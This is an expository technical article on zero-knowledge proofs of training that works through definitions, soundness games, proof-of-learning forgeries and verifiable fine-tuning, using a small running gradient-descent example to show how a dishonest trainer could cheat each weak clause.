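# Security definitions and statements for zero-knowledge proofs of training

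## Training as a function, and the tools for proving it was run

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that lets the party that trained a machine-learning model (the trainer) convince another party (the verifier) that the model was produced by running a stated training algorithm on a particular dataset. The verifier sees neither the dataset nor the model, only commitments, which are short values that fix the data and the model without revealing them. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) formulated the notion in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* for two kinds of trainer: a lender whose credit model faces complaints about fairness or privacy, and a company that rivals accuse of selling a stolen model. Both would want to show that they trained the model as claimed, but publishing the weights or the records would defeat their purpose.

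A proof of training is only as useful as the claim it establishes. The claim "We trained this model on that data" does not specify the order of the data, where the initial weights came from, or who chose them, and a dishonest trainer can exploit each of these gaps. Training must be written as a function to close them.

### Minibatch gradient descent, written out

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss measures how far the model's outputs lie from the right answers, and training is a search for weights that make the loss small. The usual method is minibatch stochastic gradient descent. The trainer starts from initial weights $w_0$, takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. For a batch $B_t$ of $m$ examples and a step size $\eta$, the learning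 rate, step $t$ is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_t} \nabla_w\, \ell(w_{t-1}; x, y).$$

The word "stochastic" refers to the batches, which software normally picks at random. But a program's random choices normally come from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short string, the seed, into as many random-looking numbers as the run needs. Once the seed is fixed, nothing random remains, and the whole run is a function

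$$w_T = \mathrm{Train}(D, w_0, h, s)$$

of the dataset $D$, the initial weights, the hyperparameters $h$ (learning rate, batch size, number of steps and whatever else the trainer sets beforehand) and the seed $s$. Often the program computes $w_0$ from the seed as well. The full sequence of weights, batches and intermediate values is the training trace.

A run small enough to do by hand shows how much hangs on the seed. Take a model with a single weight, $y = w \cdot x$, with half the squared error as its loss, so that the gradient at a point $(x, y)$ is $(wx - y)\,x$. The dataset has two points, A = (1, 2) and B = (2, 2). The learning rate is 0.1, the initial weight is 0, and the trainer uses one point per step and each point once. If A comes first,

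$$0 - 0.1\,(0 - 2) \cdot 1 = 0.2, \qquad 0.2 - 0.1\,(0.4 - 2) \cdot 2 = 0.52.$$

If B comes first,

$$0 - 0.1\,(0 - 2) \cdot 2 = 0.4, \qquad 0.4 - 0.1\,(0.4 - 2) \cdot 1 = 0.56.$$

Both runs are honest. They use the same data, algorithm, settings and starting point but end in different models. Someone who knows only the data and the algorithm has no grounds to reject either, so a trainer who prefers 0.56 can get it by choosing a seed that puts B first. The number of possible results grows from two with two points to more than anyone could list with fifty thousand points and many passes.

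The training function is exact on paper, but ordinary training hardware adds small errors (see the discussion of proof of learning below). Cryptographic proof systems avoid these errors by working with whole numbers in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime. As Garg and colleagues explain, the trainer then has to represent each real number with fixed precision and cut the result back to that precision after every multiplication. With two decimals, 0.52 becomes 52. The product of 0.1 and 3.2 becomes 10 × 320 = 3200, which the program cuts back to 32, representing 0.32. A proof covers this integer version of training, including the rounding rule.

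### Commitments, statements and witnesses

A commitment lets a party fix a message now and reveal it later, or never. The trainer combines the weight 0.52 with a fresh random string $r$ and publishes the short value $c_w = \mathrm{Com}(0.52; r)$. The commitment is *binding* if the trainer cannot later open it as 0.56, and *hiding* if nobody can tell from $c_w$ which of the two values it contains. Hiding requires the random string, because without it a verifier could compute the commitments to 0.52 and 0.56 and see which one matches. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that a zero-knowledge proof can use a commitment that its owner never opens, and proofs of training depend on this.

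The *statement* is the public part of the claim. In the example it consists of a commitment $c_D$ to the two points, the commitment $c_w$ to the final weight, the training algorithm, the initial weight 0 and the learning rate 0.1. The *witness* consists of the private values that make the statement true, here the points A and B, the weight 0.52 and the random strings used in the two commitments.

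A *relation* specifies which witnesses make which statements true. In the example, a witness fits if $c_D$ opens to the points, $c_w$ opens to the weight, and running the algorithm on the points gives that weight. The relation must also specify whether the order of the points is part of the statement or the witness. If the statement fixes the order as A, B, only the weight 0.52 fits, but if the order is part of the witness, the trainer can choose it, and 0.56 fits too.

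### What the verifier may rely on

*Completeness* requires that honest parties succeed. A trainer who ran A and then B and committed to 0.52 must be able to convince a verifier who follows the protocol.

*Soundness* means that no trainer can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. If this holds only against trainers with limited computing power, cryptographers call the system an argument instead of a proof. Balan and colleagues use "proof" for both, as does most of the literature on training. For example, soundness should stop a trainer who committed to 0.70, a weight that neither order produces.

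For claims about commitments, however, soundness alone can guarantee nothing. If a commitment is perfectly hiding, some random string opens it to 0.52 and another opens it to 0.70, even though no real trainer could find both. The claim that a suitable opening *exists* is therefore true of every commitment, including a cheating trainer's. Balan and colleagues give a similar example from hashing. The hash function SHA-256 outputs 256 bits, so at least two 257-bit inputs must share a hash. Anyone can prove that such a pair exists, but the proof does not help in finding one.

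We therefore require the stronger property of *knowledge soundness*, which means that anyone who makes the verifier accept must hold a valid witness, except with negligible probability. Cryptographers define "hold" using an extractor, an algorithm in the security proof that recovers the witness from any successful prover. In the example, it would recover the two points, the weight 0.52 and the random strings. Because the commitment is binding, a trainer from whom one can extract an opening to 0.52 cannot also have an opening to 0.70.

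*Zero knowledge* protects the trainer. It requires a simulator, an algorithm that lacks the witness yet produces conversations the verifier cannot tell from real ones, so the verifier could have produced by itself anything it learns from the proof. A verifier who knows neither point therefore learns from the proof only that the statement holds. Zero knowledge does not stop a verifier who already knows A, B and the public settings from calculating 0.52 and 0.56 by hand. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) remark in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but hide nothing.

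In many proofs, the verifier sends random challenges that the trainer cannot predict. For example, the trainer might commit to the weights 0, 0.2 and 0.52, and the verifier then picks one of the two steps to check. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* replaces the verifier's choice with a hash of the statement and all messages so far, so the trainer can write the whole proof alone and any number of verifiers can check it later. But this also lets a cheating trainer retry. If one of the two steps is false, the trainer can redo its commitments with fresh random strings until the hash selects the correct step, which takes about two attempts. A protocol is safe under this transform only if challenges that let a cheat pass are too rare to find in any feasible number of attempts.

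### Proof of learning: re-running part of the log

Allen and colleagues describe the aim of verifiable computing as assurance that Output = Program(Input), backed by a certificate that a dishonest party can forge only with negligible probability. Proof of learning, an earlier scheme that doesn't use such cryptographic proofs, had a different aim. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Proof-of-Learning* so that a trainer could show it had done the work of training, either to settle a dispute over who owns a model or to reassure a client who had outsourced the computation to strangers. They judged existing cryptographic methods unsuitable because these required changes to the algorithm, and proposed a scheme that needs little beyond good record-keeping.

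During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every $k$ steps. It also records the hyperparameters, which data points went into each batch, and a signature of those points. It encrypts this log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it, optionally with a timestamp. The verifier first checks the initial weights, which must either come with their own proof of learning or pass a statistical test of whether they were drawn from the claimed starting distribution. It then measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and re-runs the training steps that produced the $Q$ largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the data). It accepts if each result lies within a tolerance $\delta$ of the logged checkpoint.

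In the running example, the log holds the weights 0, 0.2 and 0.52 and the order A, B. With $k = 1$ and $Q = 1$, the verifier selects the second step because it changes the weight by 0.32, compared with 0.2 in the first. The verifier asks for point B, recomputes 0.52 and accepts without checking the first step.

Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the largest weight updates because a thief who trains a fresh model for a while and then splices in the stolen weights leaves one enormous update in the log. Their experiments had 390 steps per epoch, so a verifier who checked one random step per epoch would have had a 1 in 390 chance of picking that update.

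The tolerance was unavoidable because repeated training runs diverge. Jia and colleagues trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, for 200 epochs, then repeated each run with the same initial weights and batches. They divided the distance between the original and the repeat by the distance between two independently trained models, so a score of 1 means the repeat was no closer to the original than an independent model would be. The repeats scored 0.955 and 0.815 because noise from the hardware and low-level software had accumulated over about 78,000 steps. PyTorch's deterministic mode lowered the ResNet-20 score to 0.569, but it required much more computation, reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not lower the ResNet-50 score. Re-running a single step gave errors of only 0.001 and 0.002, which is why the verifier checks short stretches. An ordinary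 training run cannot be checked by repeating it from just a seed and a dataset.

### Why it does not prove correctness

The security goal of proof of learning concerns cost. Write $C_T$ for what the honest trainer spends and $C_A$ for what a forger spends by any other route. Jia and colleagues require

$$\mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A],$$

and they define a dishonest spoof as a log that passes verification and costs less to make than training did. A false log that costs more than honest training is no break under this definition. That is sensible enough in an ownership dispute, where the suspect is a thief who has the final weights and wants a history for them on the cheap. It is the wrong guarantee for a regulator or a customer who asks whether *this* data and *this* algorithm produced the model, since a trainer with a large budget and something to hide may be quite willing to pay.

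The tolerance can also let a wrong result pass. If $\delta$ is 0.05 in the running example, a log that claims the order A, B and ends in 0.56 passes, because the verifier computes 0.52, which is only 0.04 away. The relation that such a check enforces is that the logged values are close to the output of training at the steps the verifier checked.

Jia and colleagues conjectured, with support from experiments, that reconstructing a training run backwards from its final weights takes at least as much computation as training. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) refuted this claim with logs that passed verification but took significantly less computation to produce than honest training. The attack exploited the original assumption that the adversary may alter the dataset.

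Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped invent the scheme, judged it more harshly in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* and also criticized the work of Zhang and colleagues. They found that the earlier forgery worked only if the forger could choose the spacing of the checkpoints, which the verifier should decide. Their own forgeries did not need that control. One passed even when the verifier re-ran every logged stretch, and making it took less computation per logged update than evaluating the network once.

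Fang and colleagues traced the weakness to unproved assumptions. One is that honest steps are reproducible up to a known small error. They showed that a tightest possible tolerance exists for any given rate of accepting honest steps, but no one knows how to compute it, because the noise depends on the machine and the software. A fixed tolerance is therefore looser than necessary at many steps, and a forger can exploit the excess. Another assumption, that the selected steps represent the rest, is false because the forger can influence which moves are largest. Jia and colleagues had already conceded that a forger who knew $Q$ might do this, and in the later experiments, with $Q$ set to 5, the verifier never selected an invalid step.

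The remaining assumption is that knowing the final weights gives no shortcut to a fully valid log. The evidence here is more favourable to the scheme. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack, and a tolerance scaled to the size of each update stopped every forgery known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop future forgeries, and they showed that a proof would require answers to open questions about how optimisation behaves in deep networks. They suggested commitments as a promising way to keep knowledge of the final weights from making forgery easy, but warned that committing to the dataset would need particular care. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness against forgers as future work.

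Even a repaired version would expose the trainer's data, because the verifier needs the data points used in a step to re-run it. Jia and colleagues give the expected share of the dataset that the verifier sees as $1 - (1 - Qk/S)^E$, for $E$ epochs of $S$ steps, where the verifier checks $Q$ stretches of $k$ steps in each epoch. With their 200 epochs of 390 steps, checking one step per epoch reveals about 40 percent of the data, and checking one stretch of twelve steps per epoch reveals nearly all of it. They suggested running the check under secure multi-party computation, in which each side computes on data it cannot see, though this adds overhead.

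## The first formal definition and the relation it proves: Garg and co-authors, 2023

Garg and colleagues dropped the comparison of computational effort that proof of learning relies on. Under their definition, the verifier must reject a forgery even if the forger uses far more computation than honest training requires, so long as that computation is feasible. They also wanted a proof about the training process, because a proof about the finished model alone establishes too little. The only earlier cryptographic proposal they knew of, an estimate for the Ligero++ proof system, would have shown only that a linear regression model fits its data well. That approach needs a formula for the best model, which more complicated models lack, and it fails when training stops short of the best fit. A regulator also can't tell from a good fit whether the trainer followed an algorithm designed for fairness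 or privacy.

### The definition

The definition starts from a public learning algorithm $C$ that takes data and randomness and outputs a model:

$$\mathsf{model} = C(\mathsf{data}, \mathsf{rand}).$$

Compared with the function $\mathrm{Train}(D, w_0, h, s)$ above, $C$ absorbs whatever is public, such as the hyperparameters, and $\mathsf{rand}$ covers every random choice, whether or not a seed generates it. A proof of training then consists of three algorithms:

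- $\mathsf{Commit}(\mathsf{data}, \mathsf{rand})$ outputs a commitment $\sigma$ to the data and the randomness.
- $\mathsf{Prove}(\mathsf{data}, \mathsf{rand})$ outputs the model, a commitment $\sigma'$ to the model, and a proof $\pi$.
- $\mathsf{Verify}(\sigma, \sigma', \pi)$ outputs a bit $b$, which is 1 if the verifier accepts.

In the running example, $\sigma$ commits to the points A = (1, 2) and B = (2, 2) in that order, and $\sigma'$ commits to the weight 0.52. The notation omits the random strings that make the commitments hiding. These strings are easy to confuse with the randomness of training. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, credits Garg and colleagues with the first formal definition but restates it with a single random value, used to commit to the dataset, and omits the randomness of training.

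Correctness requires the verifier to accept every honest proof with probability 1. Zero knowledge requires a simulator that, given only the security parameter $\lambda$ (the number that sets the strength of the cryptography), outputs something indistinguishable from the triple $(\sigma, \sigma', \pi)$. Because the triple includes both commitments, zero knowledge protects the data as well as the model.

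Soundness takes the form of a game. For every commitment $\sigma = \mathsf{Commit}(\mathsf{data}, \mathsf{rand})$ and every feasible adversary $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\Pr\left[\, b = 1 \,\wedge\, \mathsf{model}^* \neq \mathsf{model} \;\middle|\; \begin{array}{l} (\mathsf{model}, \sigma', \pi) = \mathsf{Prove}(\mathsf{data}, \mathsf{rand}) \\ (\mathsf{model}^*, \sigma'^*, \pi^*) \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(\mathsf{data}, \mathsf{rand}) \\ b = \mathsf{Verify}(\sigma, \sigma'^*, \pi^*) \end{array} \right] = \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

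The adversary sees the data and the randomness and outputs a model, a commitment and a proof. The adversary wins if the verifier accepts even though the model differs from the one that $C$ produces.

The definition also requires that, if training takes time $T$, the proof's length grows more slowly than $T$, the trainer takes at most on the order of $T \log T$ time to make it, and the verifier takes at most on the order of $T$ time to check it. Garg and colleagues chose these limits as a middle ground between two existing families of proof systems. One gives tiny proofs but would need days to prove a few hours of training. The other proves quickly, but its proofs are at least as long as the computation. The limit on the verifier is loose, since it permits checking that takes as long as training.

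### Weak points of the soundness game

Any adversary can win the game as it is written. The adversary runs $\mathsf{Prove}$ honestly, keeps the commitment to 0.52 and the proof, and announces 0.70 as $\mathsf{model}^*$. $\mathsf{Verify}$ never receives the announced value, so it checks a genuine commitment and proof and outputs 1. The adversary wins because 0.70 differs from 0.52. Garg and colleagues evidently meant $\sigma'^*$ to be a commitment to $\mathsf{model}^*$, and their protocol does tie the proof to the committed weights, but the printed game omits this condition, as does Sharma's restatement.

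The added condition must require the adversary to output the random string that opens $\sigma'^*$ to $\mathsf{model}^*$. If it required only that such an opening exists, the adversary would win again, because a perfectly hiding commitment has an opening to every value. With this repair, soundness means that a trainer whose proof the verifier accepted cannot open the model commitment to a wrong model.

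The repaired game still does not cover a trainer who gets a proof accepted alongside a commitment it cannot open. Such a trainer gains little, because it must open the commitment, or prove something about its contents, before it can tie any prediction to the model. Garg and colleagues mention a variant in which the model is public. There the verifier checks the model directly, so this problem does not arise.

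A more serious limitation is that, in the game, $\mathsf{Commit}$ produces $\sigma$ correctly before the adversary does anything. Garg and colleagues state this assumption openly. It is suitable when an auditor or a data supplier computes the commitment, but not when a lender prepares $\sigma$ alone and has a reason to cheat.

Their protocol uses a relaxed kind of commitment that ties a dishonest committer only to a short list of possible contents, whereas an ordinary commitment ties it to one. A trainer who constructed $\sigma$ dishonestly might therefore leave open which of several datasets $\sigma$ stands for, and the definition gives no guarantee in that case.

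The assumption is hard to remove because the game has no extractor. To decide whether the adversary has cheated, the game compares $\mathsf{model}^*$ with $C(\mathsf{data}, \mathsf{rand})$. If the adversary made $\sigma$ itself, the game would have no data on which to run $C$. An extractor would solve this by recovering the data and randomness from the successful adversary.

Without knowledge soundness, the definition also gives no assurance that the prover knows the data. Suppose a supplier publishes a commitment to A and B, and a stranger who has seen neither point presents a commitment to 0.52 with an accepted proof. The soundness condition holds because 0.52 is the correct model for A and B. Knowledge soundness would rule this out. In an ownership dispute, it distinguishes a claimant who holds the training data from one who has only obtained a proof that fits it.

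In the slides of a later talk, *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues describe the stronger form of soundness, in which a cheating prover who does not know a suitable witness cannot produce a proof. The protocol may well achieve this, since its central technique normally yields proofs of knowledge. But the theorem in the original paper covers only the weaker definition, and its proof does not construct an extractor.

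Garg and colleagues sketch a remedy for the case where a trainer builds on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) and the features it trains on should come from that model. The foundation model's operator could sign the commitment to those features, or sign the features themselves and have the trainer prove in zero knowledge that it knows valid signatures on what it committed to. They left this out of the protocol because it requires far less computation than the proof of training itself.

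A trainer can compute the commitment honestly and still choose the randomness to its own advantage. The soundness condition covers every value of $\mathsf{rand}$, including one that the trainer selected after running $C$ a thousand times. Garg and colleagues note that the verifier can generate the randomness to prevent this, and that their protocol can accommodate the change. Later sections deal with the attack and its remedies.

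### The training relation, clause by clause

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues describe the form that existing proofs of training share. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and the model, then proves that it has inputs, including the data and a random seed, on which a known algorithm produces the committed model. For minibatch gradient descent, the relation to be proved has several parts.

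The statement contains commitments $c_D$, $c_0$ and $c_T$ to the data, the initial weights and the final weights, together with the architecture of the model, the hyperparameters $h$, the number of steps $T$, and either the seed or a commitment $c_s$ to it. The witness contains the dataset $D$, the seed $s$ if it is private, the random strings that open the commitments, and the training trace. The witness fits the statement if

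$$
\begin{aligned}
&c_D = \mathrm{Com}(D; r_D), \quad c_s = \mathrm{Com}(s; r_s), \quad c_0 = \mathrm{Com}(w_0; r_0) && \text{(openings)}\\
&w_0 = \mathrm{Init}(s) && \text{(initial weights)}\\
&B_t = \mathrm{Select}(D, s, t) \ \text{ for } t = 1, \dots, T && \text{(batches)}\\
&w_t = \mathrm{Update}(w_{t-1}, B_t; h) \ \text{ for } t = 1, \dots, T && \text{(updates)}\\
&c_T = \mathrm{Com}(w_T; r_T) && \text{(final weights)}
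\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathrm{Init}$ and $\mathrm{Select}$ are the public rules that turn a seed into initial weights and batches.

In the running example, suppose the committed seed gives the initial weight 0 and the order A, B. With learning rate 0.1, an update on A takes any weight $w$ to $0.9w + 0.2$, and an update on B takes it to $0.6w + 0.4$. Only the result 0.52 satisfies the whole relation. Suppose the trainer wants to present 0.70, which neither order produces from 0.

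If the proof did not check the opening of $c_D$, the trainer could leave the commitment to A and B in place and train on something else. Replacing B with the point (2, 2.9) is enough:

$$0.2 - 0.1\,(0.4 - 2.9) \cdot 2 = 0.70.$$

Sharma's thesis contains a real case of this kind, in which a bank suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. The company commits to its dataset twice, column by column for the proof of training and record by record for a comparison with the bank's records. The protocol assumes that both commitments contain the same table but does not prove it. The company could therefore train on the stolen records and submit a table without them for the comparison. Sharma calls this the most urgent gap to close.

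Without the check on the initial weights, the trainer can start from any weights. Starting from one third, the update on A gives 0.5 and the update on B then gives 0.70, so two correct steps from a false starting weight lead to the weight the trainer wanted. In a larger model, the starting point could be a stolen model, or one trained on data that the trainer never committed to. A few harmless steps on the committed data would then make it look as if the trainer had produced it from that data alone.

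Without the check on the batches, the trainer could put B first and obtain 0.56. It could also use A twice and leave B out, obtaining 0.38, or use B twice and obtain 0.64. Omitting data is the more serious abuse, because a lender could commit to a dataset that represents every group of customers well, satisfy an auditor who checks its composition, and then train on only some of the records.

Most of what the relation guarantees comes from the update clause, and a proof could fail to enforce it in several ways. If the proof ignored the clause, the trainer could write any value after 0.2, such as 0.70. If the proof checked each update separately but did not require each step to start where the previous one ended, the trainer could show a correct step on A from 0 to 0.2 and a correct step on B from 0.5 to 0.70.

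A gap within a single update has the same effect. The update on B multiplies the point's $x$ value by the prediction error, which is 0.4 − 2 = −1.6. If the proof checks this multiplication but never checks the error against the label, the trainer can enter −2.5 as the error and get 0.70 again. Sharma found this omission in the verifier for linear regression and added the missing check.

Finally, if the proof did not link $c_T$ to the last weight in the trace, the trainer could train honestly to 0.52 and publish a commitment to 0.70. The number of steps must also be fixed, because otherwise the trainer could stop after one step and present 0.2. Proofs that hide such settings need additional checks, which the next section covers.

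Garg and colleagues prove a version of this relation that has no seed. The initial weights are public, and the commitment to the data fixes the order of the first pass. For each later pass, the trainer commits to a permutation and proves that the new batches contain the old records rearranged by that permutation. This excludes 0.38 and 0.64, because no record can disappear or appear twice. But 0.56 remains possible, because the trainer can put B first when it commits to the data. The two models come from different commitments, and the verifier cannot tell which commitment the trainer would have made if it had not seen the results.

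### The algorithm that the proof covers

The protocol proves training for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will repay. The model multiplies each feature of the borrower by a weight, adds the products to get a score $z$, and converts the score into a probability with the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training uses minibatch updates like those in the running example, with the probability minus the true label as the error.

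The exponential is expensive to prove. Garg and colleagues replace the function with three straight pieces:

$$f(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < -\tfrac12 \\ z + \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \le z < \tfrac12 \\ 1 & z \ge \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

The two functions agree at $z = 0$ but differ considerably nearby. At a score of 0.5, the original gives a probability of 0.62 and the replacement gives 1. If the borrower repaid, ordinary logistic regression has an error of −0.38 and keeps adjusting the weights, while the replacement has no error, so that record no longer changes them. The two algorithms can therefore produce different weights from the same data, batches and starting point, and the proof covers only the algorithm that uses the replacement.

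Garg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes of this kind had little effect on accuracy. These studies support using the modified algorithm, but they do not show that ordinary training would have produced the committed weights. A verifier who reads "trained by logistic regression" in a certificate needs to know which function $C$ contains. Tan and colleagues object that approximations like this one are too inaccurate for their purpose of bounding how far a model is from the best possible one. Their objection does not apply to a statement that names the approximation as part of the algorithm.

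The number format is part of the statement for the same reason. In the protocol's fixed-point format, the upper half of the finite field represents negative numbers, so a positive value that grew too large would count as negative. Garg and colleagues assume a bound on every number that arises in training and choose a field large enough for that bound.

After a multiplication, the protocol also rounds up or down at random. The probabilities depend on the digits it removes, so 1.1 becomes 1 nine times out of ten and 2 otherwise. With two decimals, as in the earlier examples, the product of 0.13 and 2.50 is 3250 in integer form and becomes 32 or 33 with equal probability. Random numbers called masks decide the outcome, so the commitment to $\mathsf{rand}$ contains the masks as well as the permutations.

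The proof shows that each mask lies in the permitted range, but it cannot show that the trainer drew the mask at random. A trainer who selects the masks can therefore choose whether each product rounds up or down. Each choice changes a product by at most one unit in the last place, but Garg and colleagues do not measure how much many such choices could change the final weights. In the activation function, where a rounding error could put a score on the wrong side of a threshold, the verifier also runs a check that forces exact rounding.

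### What the benchmark measured

Garg and colleagues tested their protocol on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The protocol has three phases. The offline phase prepares random values and can run before any data exist. The data-check phase shows that the trainer encoded the data consistently, and the online phase proves the training itself.

| Phase | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|
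| Offline | not measured | under 140 MB, estimated |
| Data checks | 3,690 s | about 5 MB |
| Online | 518 s | about 200 MB |
| All phases | at least 4,208 s | under 350 MB |
| Plain training, for comparison | about 1 s | none |

The time for the data checks comes from a run with batches of 256 records, and the online figures come from a run with batches of 1,024. The two measured phases together took about 4,200 times as long as plain training. Part of the overhead comes from arithmetic in a large field, which ordinary processors do not support directly. Training in that field without a proof took about 11.5 seconds, even with the rounding and the activation function left out. The offline phase would add to the total, but Garg and colleagues had not implemented it and estimated only the size of its proofs.

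Checking the online proof took about half a minute. A verifier who had the data could have retrained the model in a small fraction of that time. The proof's benefit to the verifier at this scale is assurance about data it may not see. The definition's loose limit on verification time permits a check that is slower than retraining.

The implementation also replaces "negligible probability" with a specific number. The trainer simulates a computation among 512 imaginary parties, each holding a share of the data that reveals nothing by itself, and commits to what every party saw. The verifier then picks some of the parties at random, and the trainer opens their records. By Garg and colleagues' formula, a cheating trainer goes undetected in this part of the check with probability about $2^{-64}$.

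That is ample if a live verifier picks the parties. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, a cheating trainer can retry and would need around $2^{64}$ attempts. This would take a great deal of computation, but it is much less security than the 115 bits that Garg and colleagues chose for the hash-based part of the proof. Public verification, which they advertise in their slides, depends on a non-interactive proof of this kind.

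The proof looks smallest next to the dataset, at less than a tenth of its size. But the dataset takes up 4 GB only because each entry is stored as a 16-byte field element. As ordinary 64-bit numbers, the entries would take up half the space, and the proof would be about 16 percent of the dataset's size.

The comparison also assumes a single pass through the data. One pass has 256 batches at 765 KB each, or 196 MB in total, which is nearly all of the online proof. Each further pass adds the same amount, so after little more than twenty passes the proof would be larger than the 4 GB encoding. Proving time grows in the same way, because the protocol encodes the reshuffled data and repeats the data checks for each pass. At the measured speeds, about twenty passes would take a day. Sharma estimates that proving several hundred passes would take days and judges the protocol impractical beyond proof-of-concept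 runs.

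## Fixing hyperparameters, data source and sampler: a fine-tuning proof of 2025

Garg and colleagues treated the learning rate, batch size and number of steps as public parts of the algorithm. A company that adapts a language model may prefer to keep some of these settings secret. Its customers may want proof of more than correct arithmetic, such as a limit on the share of medical records in the training data or evidence that every example had a suitable licence. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes such conditions in the statement to be proved.

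Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. To limit the computation the proof requires, Akgül and colleagues freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. A layer that multiplied its input by a matrix $W$ now multiplies it by $W + BA$, where the trained matrices $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries than $W$.

The statement contains four digests, which are short hash values:

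- $h_0$ fixes the public initial model.
- $h_T$ fixes the final model.
- $h_\Pi$ fixes the policy manifest, a document that lists data sources and licences, preprocessing code, the sampler, the optimiser settings and the permitted approximation errors.
- $c_D$ fixes the data. It is the root of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which each leaf is the hash of one example together with its label, source and licence.

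The trainer publishes $h_0$, $h_\Pi$ and $c_D$ before training and releases $h_T$ with the proof afterwards.

The design defines the model digest $h_t$ in two incompatible ways. The first is the hash of the current weights, which a customer can check by hashing the model they received. The second is the hash of the previous digest, the latest update, the learning rate and a record of the batch. This digest depends on the whole history of the run, so the customer cannot recompute it from the weights and needs a further proof that it belongs to the model they received.

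### A hidden learning rate

Any setting that the statement leaves open gives the trainer a way to steer the result. In the running example, one step on A from $w_0 = 0$ with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_1 = 0 - \eta\,(0 - 2)\cdot 1 = 2\eta.$$

A learning rate of 0.45 gives a weight of 0.9, and a trainer who wants 0.70 picks 0.35. The data, the starting weight and the update all pass their checks. In a larger model, one rate moves all the weights along a single line, so the trainer cannot reach every possible model in one step, but it can still choose how far along that line to move them.

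Committing to the rate does not solve this, because the commitment hides whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.45. The verifier must either see the rate or receive a proof that it lies in an agreed range. Suppose the range is 0.05 to 0.15, or 5 to 15 in hundredths. For a hidden rate of $v$ hundredths, the trainer writes $v - 5$ and $15 - v$ as four-digit binary numbers and proves that every digit $b$ is 0 or 1 by showing that $b(b-1) = 0$. If $v = 45$, the second difference is −30, which the finite field represents as a number far too large for four binary digits. The same check excludes negative rates, which would make the model fit the data worse.

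A range check constrains the trainer less as the range widens. After a step on A and a step on B, the weight is $6\eta - 8\eta^2$. Learning rates $\eta$ from 0.05 to 0.15 give final weights from 0.28 to 0.72, so the trainer who wanted 0.70 can get 0.68 or 0.72 without breaking any rule.

In Akgül and colleagues' protocol, the proof compares the constants it used with the manifest whose hash is $h_\Pi$. This check is useful only if the verifier reads the manifest, since a manifest with an absurd rate also has a valid hash. Reading it reveals the settings to the verifier. A trainer who wants to hide them would need a hiding commitment and range checks instead.

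In the paper's tests, raising the learning rate during a run or changing one of the optimiser's averaging constants made proofs fail. This confirms that the proof checks those two settings. The paper's list of optimiser settings omits the learning rate used.

The statement must also fix the initial state of the optimiser, AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares to compute each update. The written claim requires each average to follow from the previous one but does not set the initial averages to zero. A trainer who could choose those initial values could steer the first training steps.

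### Schedules, stopping times and several configurations

Most training runs change the learning rate as they go. If the proof checks each step's rate against a range separately, the trainer can choose any rate in that range at every step. After an honest first step to 0.2, a step on B with rate $\eta_2$ gives $0.2 + 3.2\,\eta_2$, so a rate of 0.15625 produces exactly 0.70. The statement should specify a formula for the whole schedule, such as a short rise followed by a gradual decline, and fix or range-check its few parameters.

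Choosing when to stop gives the trainer similar freedom. If the trainer keeps alternating between A and B at rate 0.1, the weight goes through 0.2, 0.52, 0.668 and about 0.80, and a trainer who may stop anywhere can present any of these values. A public number of steps prevents this, but many trainers stop when the model no longer improves on held-out data. To cover early stopping, the relation must include the held-out data and the stopping rule, and the trainer must prove that the stopping condition was not met at any earlier check. Akgül and colleagues set aside 5 percent of each category for early stopping but leave these evaluations outside the proof. Their manifest sets a budget of epochs and batches. If that budget is only a maximum, the verifier must trust the trainer's explanation of why a run ended early.

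Publishing the configuration before training does not prevent selection either. A trainer could register three manifests, with rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, train all three models, and release whichever of the results, 0.28, 0.52 or 0.72, it prefers. The proof would be genuine and its manifest would predate the run. Akgül and colleagues let a notary record the digests, but their protocol does not limit how many manifests a trainer may register. A stricter statement would require each planned release to have an identifier with a single configuration, or require the trainer to show the verifier every configuration it registered. If the trainer proves only that it used one of $k$ committed configurations, the verifier knows only that the model is one of $k$ possible results. Trying several configurations is ordinary practice, so a statement could also permit it and require the trainer to prove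 the rule it used to pick the winner.

### Quotas and hidden batches

The quotas limit how often the trainer may use each category of data. Let $e_t$ be a list with a 1 for every example in batch $t$ and a 0 for every other example, and let the matrix $M$ assign examples to categories. The trainer proves that, in each epoch,

$$\sum_t M e_t \le \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ contains one ceiling per category. In the experiments, the ceilings included 600 medical and 900 financial examples per epoch.

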